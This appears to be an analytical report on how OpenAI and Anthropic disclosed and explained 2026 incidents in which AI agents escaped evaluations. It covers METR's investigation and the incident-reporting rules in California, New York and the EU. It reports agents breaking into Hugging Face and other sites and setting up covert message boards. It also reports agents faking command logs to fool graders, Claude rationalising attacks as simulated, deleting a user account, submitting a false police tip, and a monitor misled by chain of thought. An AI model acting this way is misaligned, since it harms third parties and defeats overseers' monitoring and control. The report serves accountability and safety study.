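In the July 28 update, OpenAI wrote that it had not identified "any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI limited this claim to what it had found so far and to incidents comparable to the compromise of an entire platform. In the same update, it mentioned that agents in other evaluations had used a few accounts on outside services.

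Readers had some notice of other incidents. Axios noted that on July 20, the day before OpenAI's first statement, the company had described a different model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. In August, OpenAI added that agents in an unrelated project had used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on May 26. The company had no evidence linking this to the July attack.

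OpenAI had not disclosed the German wiki incident at all. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, September 4) reported that agents had turned the site into a message board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials had learned of this "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. The company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story appeared, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

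If "weeks" meant at least two, OpenAI knew about the wiki before it published its technical report on August 26. It is less clear whether it knew on July 28. The August report discussed how agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels. The wiki was an obvious example, but OpenAI used a hypothetical one instead. OpenAI could argue that the incident belonged elsewhere, because the report concerned Hugging Face and taking over a wiki is less serious than breaking into a company's servers. Willison asked whether the company had tried to cover the incident up, and wrote that this part of the story made no sense to him.

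METR had written in a footnote to its August report that several OpenAI researchers had described a general tendency among these models, going back to at least May, to set up unauthorised message boards. It did not mention that this involved other people's websites.

Outsiders then found more sites. On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites and that experts were criticising OpenAI for its silence about the wiki. A week later, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). The incidents involving government websites became public on September 25, and four more incidents followed on October 16.

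The two critical ratings in October are the hardest to reconcile with the July 28 sentence, but they do not prove it false. A rating can reflect what might have happened as well as the damage done, and the sentence would have been false only if OpenAI already knew in July of something equally serious. The sentence's main weakness was that OpenAI did not say how much it had checked. OpenAI later searched the records of millions of runs, which suggests that much of the checking had not been done by July 28.

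OpenAI's August description of the break-in has held up less well. The company called it an "outlier scenario" resulting from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The exact combination may have been rare, but in the same investigation OpenAI had found that its agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around restrictions as training went on. The wiki and the later disclosures make the underlying behaviour look less exceptional. Anthropic and Meta also reported within weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

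### How reliable is METR's investigation?

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had six days at OpenAI's offices to analyze more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. This was too much to read in the time, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. The work used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

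The analysis tools made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. One agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face, labeled to look like a routine diagnostic test. The first tool to analyze this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second tool suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

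METR warned that its report may therefore overstate how honest the agents were, or how capable and well organised they were. METR saw no case of an analysis tool lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was missing because test environments had reset and erased recent history. METR's search also found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

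OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and thought that a scorer checking for cheating would probably have used similar transcripts. Both findings could be true if the graders and monitors used other records. METR could not determine whether they did, because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

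These problems affect some of METR's findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 communicating agents is fairly solid, since OpenAI found their transcripts with a simple text search and METR checked the coverage. The figure of 700 attackers and the conclusion about their motive depend more on the judgement of AI tools. Even half as many attackers would be far more than the July statement suggested, so a moderate error in that figure would not change the conclusion that the statement understated the attack.

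### OpenAI's openness and the terms it set

OpenAI can make a good case that it was more open than most companies in its position. It called its July findings "preliminary" and published them within a day of making the connection. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI then gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. METR called this release an excellent precedent.

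OpenAI's handling of the inquiry also counts in its favour. METR's visit was supposed to last two days, but the first transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, so OpenAI invited the team back with much fuller data. METR had offered to publish using the incomplete set, and a company determined to keep the reported number of agents small would have let it do so.

Critics can reply that OpenAI chose what the investigators would examine. It limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 because, it said, agents first gained administrator access to the message-board software on June 26 and the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. These dates are sensible for studying the attack, but they excluded the first warning signs in May and most of the breach of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident.

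METR had published an outline of what such an inquiry should cover, including whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Its agreement with OpenAI left out that question and, at OpenAI's request, added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Within two weeks of METR's report, outsiders were showing that the omitted question was very important.

METR's period may also have ended too early to include evidence about motive. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a later account in which OpenAI reported that five agents retrieved private grading code from its own research computers on July 19, six days after METR's period ended. If METR is right about the motive, these agents got what the attackers had been looking for.

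OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its editing decisions. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

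OpenAI's own report had omissions too. Forlini noted that it left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's. METR partly filled the first gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, so the agents were not simply following a badly written prompt.

The public had to wait for these details. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI's 37-page report followed on August 26. Five weeks is quick for an investigation of this size, but OpenAI could have disclosed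 the July outage before the full report was ready.

OpenAI's prompt admission in July may also have been partly due to the likelihood of being identified. Hugging Face had already found an OpenAI server name in its evidence and would probably have identified the company before long. When OpenAI officials learned of the German wiki, nobody outside the company appears to have known about it, and the officials said nothing until outside researchers and Reuters made it public. The incidents also differed in severity, which alone could explain the different responses. But the contrast fits the pattern Amir, Levi and Livne found among companies hit by cyberattacks, whose managers were more willing to disclose an attack when investors already suspected one.

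### California's lawsuit

State officials began asking for OpenAI's records in August. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week of the technical report, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. California sued on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reported the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

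OpenAI's August account is probably important evidence on that point. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May, had linked an alert to the evaluation in June, and had found in early July that agents had taken control of internal software. After July 5, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have expected agents to get past the company's controls. OpenAI has a better argument about the scale of what followed, since it had repaired the flaw it knew about and described the July break-in as the first known attack of its kind. Someone who foresaw that an agent might escape would not necessarily have foreseen that hundreds would cooperate in attacking another company.

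The lawsuit could also answer questions that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded. If the case proceeds, California can ask for the internal messages from May and June, which would show who knew about the agents' behaviour, whom they told, and why the tests continued.

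## Anthropic's corrected explanation of its evaluation incidents

OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review old tests of Claude's hacking ability. The review began on July 23, 2026, two days after the statement. A week later, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, and blamed this mainly on a mistake in setting up the tests. In September it added a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also been at fault. Its first explanation had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

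### From three incidents to four

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude got into real systems. It attacked the same company in four runs and one other organisation in each of the remaining two. Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises for all six runs, in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

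The company published its revised account on September 9, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Records searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | An operational failure, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
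| Worst effect on one company | Claude took credentials and gained access to several hundred database rows | Claude also downloaded all users' email addresses and deleted an account |

The first search missed the January incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had used agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. It noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, and found the fourth incident in the missing set. The figure of 141,006 had made the July search look exhaustive, but Anthropic did not yet know how many transcripts it should have been searching, so it misjudged its coverage, which is part of the earlier formula for confirmed counts.

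The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others of "similar or worse severity".

Many more break-ins of this kind are therefore unlikely, though how unlikely depends on how reliably Claude recognises them. The search found all four known incidents, which is a good sign, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before it ran the search.

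Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began searching the transcripts, although The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives the impression that the search uncovered them.

### Did the incidents turn out to be more severe?

Anthropic's September assessment reported worse damage to one company than its July account had. In July, Anthropic described the most serious impact as the theft of credentials and access to "several hundred rows of production data". The September assessment found that in the most aggressive of the four runs against that company, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded every user's email address, collected users' chat histories and deleted a user's account.

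The model counted 433 users, so "several hundred rows" was about right. But someone who read the July report would have thought the model only copied data, when it had also deleted an account. The deletion was in a transcript Anthropic already had, though it may have been easy to miss because that run contained more than 2,000 actions and Anthropic published less than a week after finding the incidents. Anthropic may also have told the company about the deletion privately. Even so, deleting an account is a different kind of harm from copying one, and the public report did not mention it.

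Other details became less alarming. Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems had installed it. In July, Anthropic identified one of these as a security company's scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new software in isolation to check whether it is dangerous. Even so, one of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to get into the company's live database.

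On September 10 Anthropic corrected two errors in the new assessment. The harmful code had been available for less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and a research model had got into one neighbouring system rather than several. Both errors had made Claude's behaviour look worse than it was, as we would expect from honest mistakes made under time pressure.

### Why the models' own explanations were not enough

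In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) It reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were simulated. The evidence for that belief was mostly Claude's chain of thought, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

In a letter published on August 10, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress identified the weakness in this argument (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that models' written reasoning often omits what drives their behaviour, and asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated belief in any other way. A month later, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims" based only on what Claude said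 it believed.

A model may write that it is in a simulation because the evidence points that way, or because this conclusion lets it continue its task. The sentence in the transcript is the same either way, so to find out which reason applies, an investigator has to change the evidence and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic tested whether a belief that it was in a simulation explained what Mythos 5 did. It restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and let them continue many times. If the belief explained the behavior, signs that the internet was real should have made Mythos 5 stop. In reruns starting just before the model committed to publishing the harmful code, these signs made it much more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. But it still went on acting outside the test environment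 in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw.

When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the code by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model seems to have needed near certainty that the system was real before it would stop, when reasonable suspicion should have been enough.

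Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly described only about 1% that way. Anthropic concluded that the context of the task had biased the model's reading. That is probably right, but some of the gap has a more innocent explanation, because the copies had not seen the instructions saying there was no internet access, and Anthropic asked them directly whether the evidence looked real.

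Follow-up questions gave similar but weaker results. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this in as many as 88% of answers, but fewer than 200 actions later it did so in about 15%. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time, rather than 13%, when told that no operator would read its answer. Anthropic warned that the wording of its questions affected the answers.

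The weakest evidence came from tools designed to translate a model's internal activity into words. The tools found some sign that Mythos 5 registered its surroundings as real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which it called them simulated. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considered the results inconclusive on their own. The results suggest that the model may have had doubts it did not write down, but they do not show that it was lying.

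### When the stated reasons held up

The same methods partly supported Opus 4.7's explanation. The model had written that its target was a real company but also part of the exercise, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and could be reached from the exercise's network. When Anthropic reran the exercise with further proof that the company was real, the model's behavior changed little. But a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

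Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have acted because it believed it had permission. It was reckless because it hardly ever checked. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had. A model's stated reasons can be useful evidence, but an investigator cannot know how useful without testing them.

The most reassuring detail in the July report had been that the third model, an unreleased research model, realised it had broken into a real company and stopped by itself. Fortune (2026) repeated this the next day. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might behave better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

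When Anthropic restarted this model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have taken about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions depended on one another, as Anthropic thought possible, it might have continued indefinitely.

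The suggestion about more advanced models has not held up well either. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22%. Anthropic cautioned against reading much into the exact rates, partly because its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they concluded the tests were simulated.

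### The test set-up and the training

Anthropic's new assessment in September added to the operational explanation without withdrawing it. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. For that reason, Anthropic was less worried about this incident than the others.

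The research model lost its target because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. When Anthropic reran the test with an option to end an impossible task, the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. A model is more likely to look beyond its assigned target when it can neither complete its task nor end it. Impossible tasks had also contributed to OpenAI's break-in.

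The July explanation was therefore incomplete. The open connection was necessary for the break-ins, but it did not determine what the models would do once they were online. Evidence from elsewhere had supported this conclusion within days. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests. According to Casar's letter, an agent had created fake online profiles to pressure a person overseeing a software project. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection could not explain what happened.

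By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described two faults in the models alongside the operational failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before and had described them in the reports it publishes with new models, but its tests before release had not shown that the behaviour could become this serious.

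The September assessment also linked the worst incident to a product decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish them, and one without. Anthropic had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the version without the tasks, and now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

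Nobody outside the company could have learned this from the transcripts, and the admission is damaging to Anthropic because it concerns a choice between safety and convenience. That makes it harder to argue that Anthropic revised its account only as far as outsiders forced it to. Anthropic still could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

### A monitor that accepted the same reasoning

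Anthropic then checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward and is meant to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had treated the actions as causing no real harm because the model had written that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

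The monitor had made the same mistake as the July report. But hiding the reasoning would not work in every case, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was doing. An investigator may need to read a transcript with and without the reasoning and look into cases where the two readings differ.

The search of 9.2 million transcripts also used Claude as the reader, so it could have had the same weakness. The search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, which suggests that Claude was not easily misled, at least in that case.

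Anthropic's other safeguards worked better. Its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three original incidents. Anthropic had claimed in July that the safeguards on its public models would have worked, but it didn't publish tests to support this until September.

### Was haste to blame?

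Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It began the review on July 23, identified the three incidents the next day, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, and published its report on July 30. None of the organisations had detected the intrusions, according to Fortune, so Anthropic could have waited longer with little risk that a victim would disclose them first. It also promised to update the report if details changed.

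The tests described in September took weeks, so requiring them first would have delayed any disclosure until then. Haste is a good explanation for the missing fourth incident and the lack of reruns.

It is a poor explanation for the wording. Anthropic could just as quickly have written that the models "described the internet as simulated", which was true, as that they believed it was. Its July report already contained reasons to doubt that they believed this. It quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic could have published the count immediately and left the cause open.

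The July explanation was also convenient for Anthropic, which listed it among the ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Customers are likely to worry less about a badly configured test than about a reckless model. But Anthropic also wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, and it listed precautions that both it and Irregular had failed to take.

Many readers would have learned only the first explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's article on the September assessment still stated that "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it," which is close to the explanation Anthropic had just revised.

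### Casar's unanswered questions

The August letter also asked whether Anthropic now believed it had found every unauthorised action. Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that the company had failed to say whether the three incidents were the only ones, had withheld the logs and had given little detail about the results of its follow-up experiments. One week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident.

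Casar asked the right question, but Anthropic did not answer it. The company found in August that its first search had missed some transcripts. If it knew this when it replied, it could not honestly have assured Congress that there were only three incidents, and saying nothing was better than giving a false assurance. But it could have written that it was still searching. Its silence is much harder to defend if it already knew about the January incident on August 24, which is unclear because Anthropic dates the discovery only to August.

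Anthropic argued that it had to protect the affected organisations, which is a sensible reason to withhold most of the transcripts. But in July it had promised to release one redacted transcript, from the Mythos 5 incident, within a week. It appears to have done so only with the September assessment, since Casar was still asking for logs in early September. Until then, outsiders could judge what the model had believed only from quotations Anthropic had selected.

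Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23. Anthropic's August 31 post partly addresses the related question of what the company could have known. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and third-party tests were the largest gap. The record of the January break-in therefore existed for about seven months before Anthropic found it.

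An independent investigation by METR should provide a better check than either side's letters. Anthropic's agreement with METR was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. It covers all four incidents, gives METR transcripts from outside the incident periods, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. This is broader access than OpenAI allowed, and it should help METR judge whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern.

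### The false police tip

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had bypassed restrictions on data and tools, run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and submitted forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

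Anthropic had sorted the behaviour into four categories, and at least two of the cases belonged to the same category. The "4" in the headline of Rijo (2026), *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, is the number of categories, but readers could take it as the number of incidents.

One of those two involved the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a police website about unsolved murders and filled in a tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

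Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, which the police had not known about. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger at the delay. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it. In July, the company contacted the hacked organisations three days after identifying the incidents. If it acted as quickly this time, nearly all of the delay came from failing to notice what its model had done.

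The tip did little damage, as Anthropic said, because the police website marked it as spam and no investigator saw it. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The police reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", who may consider the incident serious even though the tip was filtered out.

The September assessment had given no indication of such cases. Apart from the four break-ins, Anthropic had reported finding no incidents of "similar or worse severity", which could be true even if it had found many less severe ones. OpenAI had similarly limited its July 28 statement about other incidents. Readers of either statement could easily have concluded that the company had found nothing else worth mentioning.

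Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from completing a task instead of stopping. That explanation does not fit the police tip well, because Claude had instructions to think up tasks and perform them on live websites, and submitting a form is an obvious example. Anthropic could have foreseen this when it designed the exercise and prevented it by using copies of the pages. It has since suspended live web access in all its internal tests.

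## What reporting rules require at first and later

California has had a law on reporting AI safety incidents since January 2026, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI therefore decided for itself what to publish and when. Older rules on data breaches and cyberattacks leave companies less choice. Many of these rules require staged reporting, in which an organisation sends a short notice early and fuller reports as it learns more.

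### Staged reporting in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice must cover what happened, the likely consequences and the response. Where possible, it must also give the approximate number of people and records involved. An organisation that doesn't have all of this at first can send the rest in phases, without undue further delay. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must tell them too.

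NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing, requires organisations to report significant incidents in stages. Within 24 hours of learning of an incident, an organisation sends an early warning, including whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries might be affected. Within 72 hours, it sends a first assessment of severity and impact. Within a month of that assessment, it sends a final report with a detailed description and the likely root cause. If the incident is still going on then, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

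This order makes sense because a company often knows within a day that something serious has happened but may need weeks to learn why. If Anthropic had followed the NIS2 stages in July 2026, it could have announced three break-ins and left the cause for a later report.

Both European deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, which European data protection regulators interpret as being reasonably certain that a breach has happened. A company can therefore gain time by investigating slowly. The regulators try to counter this by not penalising an organisation that reports an incident and later finds there was no breach. The SEC's rule has a similar weakness, because its deadline starts when the company itself decides that an incident is material.

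In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR rule on reporting data breaches. Organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk.

### Do early deadlines make reports less accurate?

There is little direct evidence on whether shorter deadlines make first reports less accurate. A good test would compare similar data breaches under different deadlines. Washington State cut its deadline for notifying residents from 45 days to 30 in March 2020, so a researcher could check whether organisations there corrected their counts of people affected more often afterwards.

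Individual cases suggest that early deadlines produce poor counts. Change Healthcare met its deadline by reporting a placeholder of 500 people. 23andMe's first count for the British and Canadian regulators was less than a sixth of the final total, but the company sent them a much better one within two weeks. The public had to wait until December for a figure, which left customers worse off than the regulators, even though the regulators' first count was low.

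Quick reports can also be accurate. The first 26 companies to file under the SEC's rule typically did so within days of detecting the incident, and only two later disclosed a material impact they had missed at first. Without a slower group for comparison, we can't tell whether more time would have reduced that number.

More time would not have fixed some of the worst reports. More than 100 people at Cruise had discussed the dragging hours before the company filed a crash report that omitted it. Anthropic had no legal deadline in July 2026 and still described the cause more confidently than its evidence supported. A short deadline is reasonable for reporting that an incident happened and roughly how large it was, but not for explaining its cause.

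### The AI rules in December 2026

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for imminent risks | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | None, but the developer may amend |
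| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four items | Text largely follows California's |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system on the EU market | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | The Commission published a draft form in September 2025 | A complete report must follow an incomplete one |
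| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response, and root cause as far as known | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
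| US crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | Certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on shortly before impact | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some others | NHTSA | A standard form with details of the vehicle, the crash and the injuries | Yes, if the company learns materially new facts |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply with this duty by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has refused to sign.

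New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The amendments bring it closer to California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

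Accounts differ slightly on when New York's 72-hour reporting period begins. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says it begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes one has occurred. The second reading leaves less room for delay, because a company can have good reason to believe an incident has occurred long before it formally decides so.

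The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires only four items in a report, and these do not include the number of people, systems or agents involved, the cause, or any earlier warnings. OpenAI's statement of July 21 would have come close to meeting the requirements, even though it did not mention hundreds of agents or the outage two weeks earlier. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but does not have to, so OpenAI would have had no duty to correct its statement, and an understated first report could remain the only one.

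SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The exception protects honest mistakes in an early report, but the rule does little to stop a developer from describing a less serious incident accurately while leaving out most of the facts. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

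### Would the 2026 break-ins have to be reported?

SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. One is access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. Another is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

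The remaining category requires no injury, but a model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions to the July break-in and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

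They thought the evaluation condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. Whether the deception condition was met was uncertain, since nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

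The case for deception became stronger in August, when METR reported that agents had faked records of their commands and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. But this evidence took five weeks and a large investigation to produce. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires companies to know, before they report, what only an investigation can establish.

At a hearing on August 10, more than two weeks before METR's report, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That limit is reasonable because an agency flooded with minor reports might miss the serious ones, but a break-in by hundreds of agents into another company's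 servers was not routine.

Anthropic's four incidents were even less likely to qualify under California's definition. Claude behaved recklessly, but Anthropic did not find that it had set out to deceive the company or evade its monitoring. The false police tip and the takeover of the German wiki caused no injury. New York and Illinois have copied the definition, so a shorter deadline in New York would not make any of these cases reportable.

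It is unclear whether European rules required a report. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems on the market, and the Act generally exempts testing before release. The GDPR would apply only if the stolen datasets contained personal data, and the duty to notify would then fall mainly on Hugging Face and its customers. The code of practice is the most likely to apply, because it mentions cyberattacks and one of the models involved was already on sale. If it applied, OpenAI would have had until about July 25 to send a first report. But OpenAI could argue that the damage was too limited to count as a serious incident, and that most of the attackers ran on a prototype it never planned to release.

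The crash-reporting order avoids much of this uncertainty. A company can tell whether an airbag went off or someone went to hospital without deciding what caused the crash. An equivalent trigger for AI agents might be an agent entering a system that its developer had not authorised it to use. Some reports would prove trivial, but the developer would not have to settle questions about deception before reporting.

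OpenAI proposed something similar in August, with only days left in California's legislative session. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The extension would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face break-in and probably Anthropic's most serious incidents. It would probably exclude the wiki, the police tip and the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems, which was an early warning.

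### What companies have reported so far

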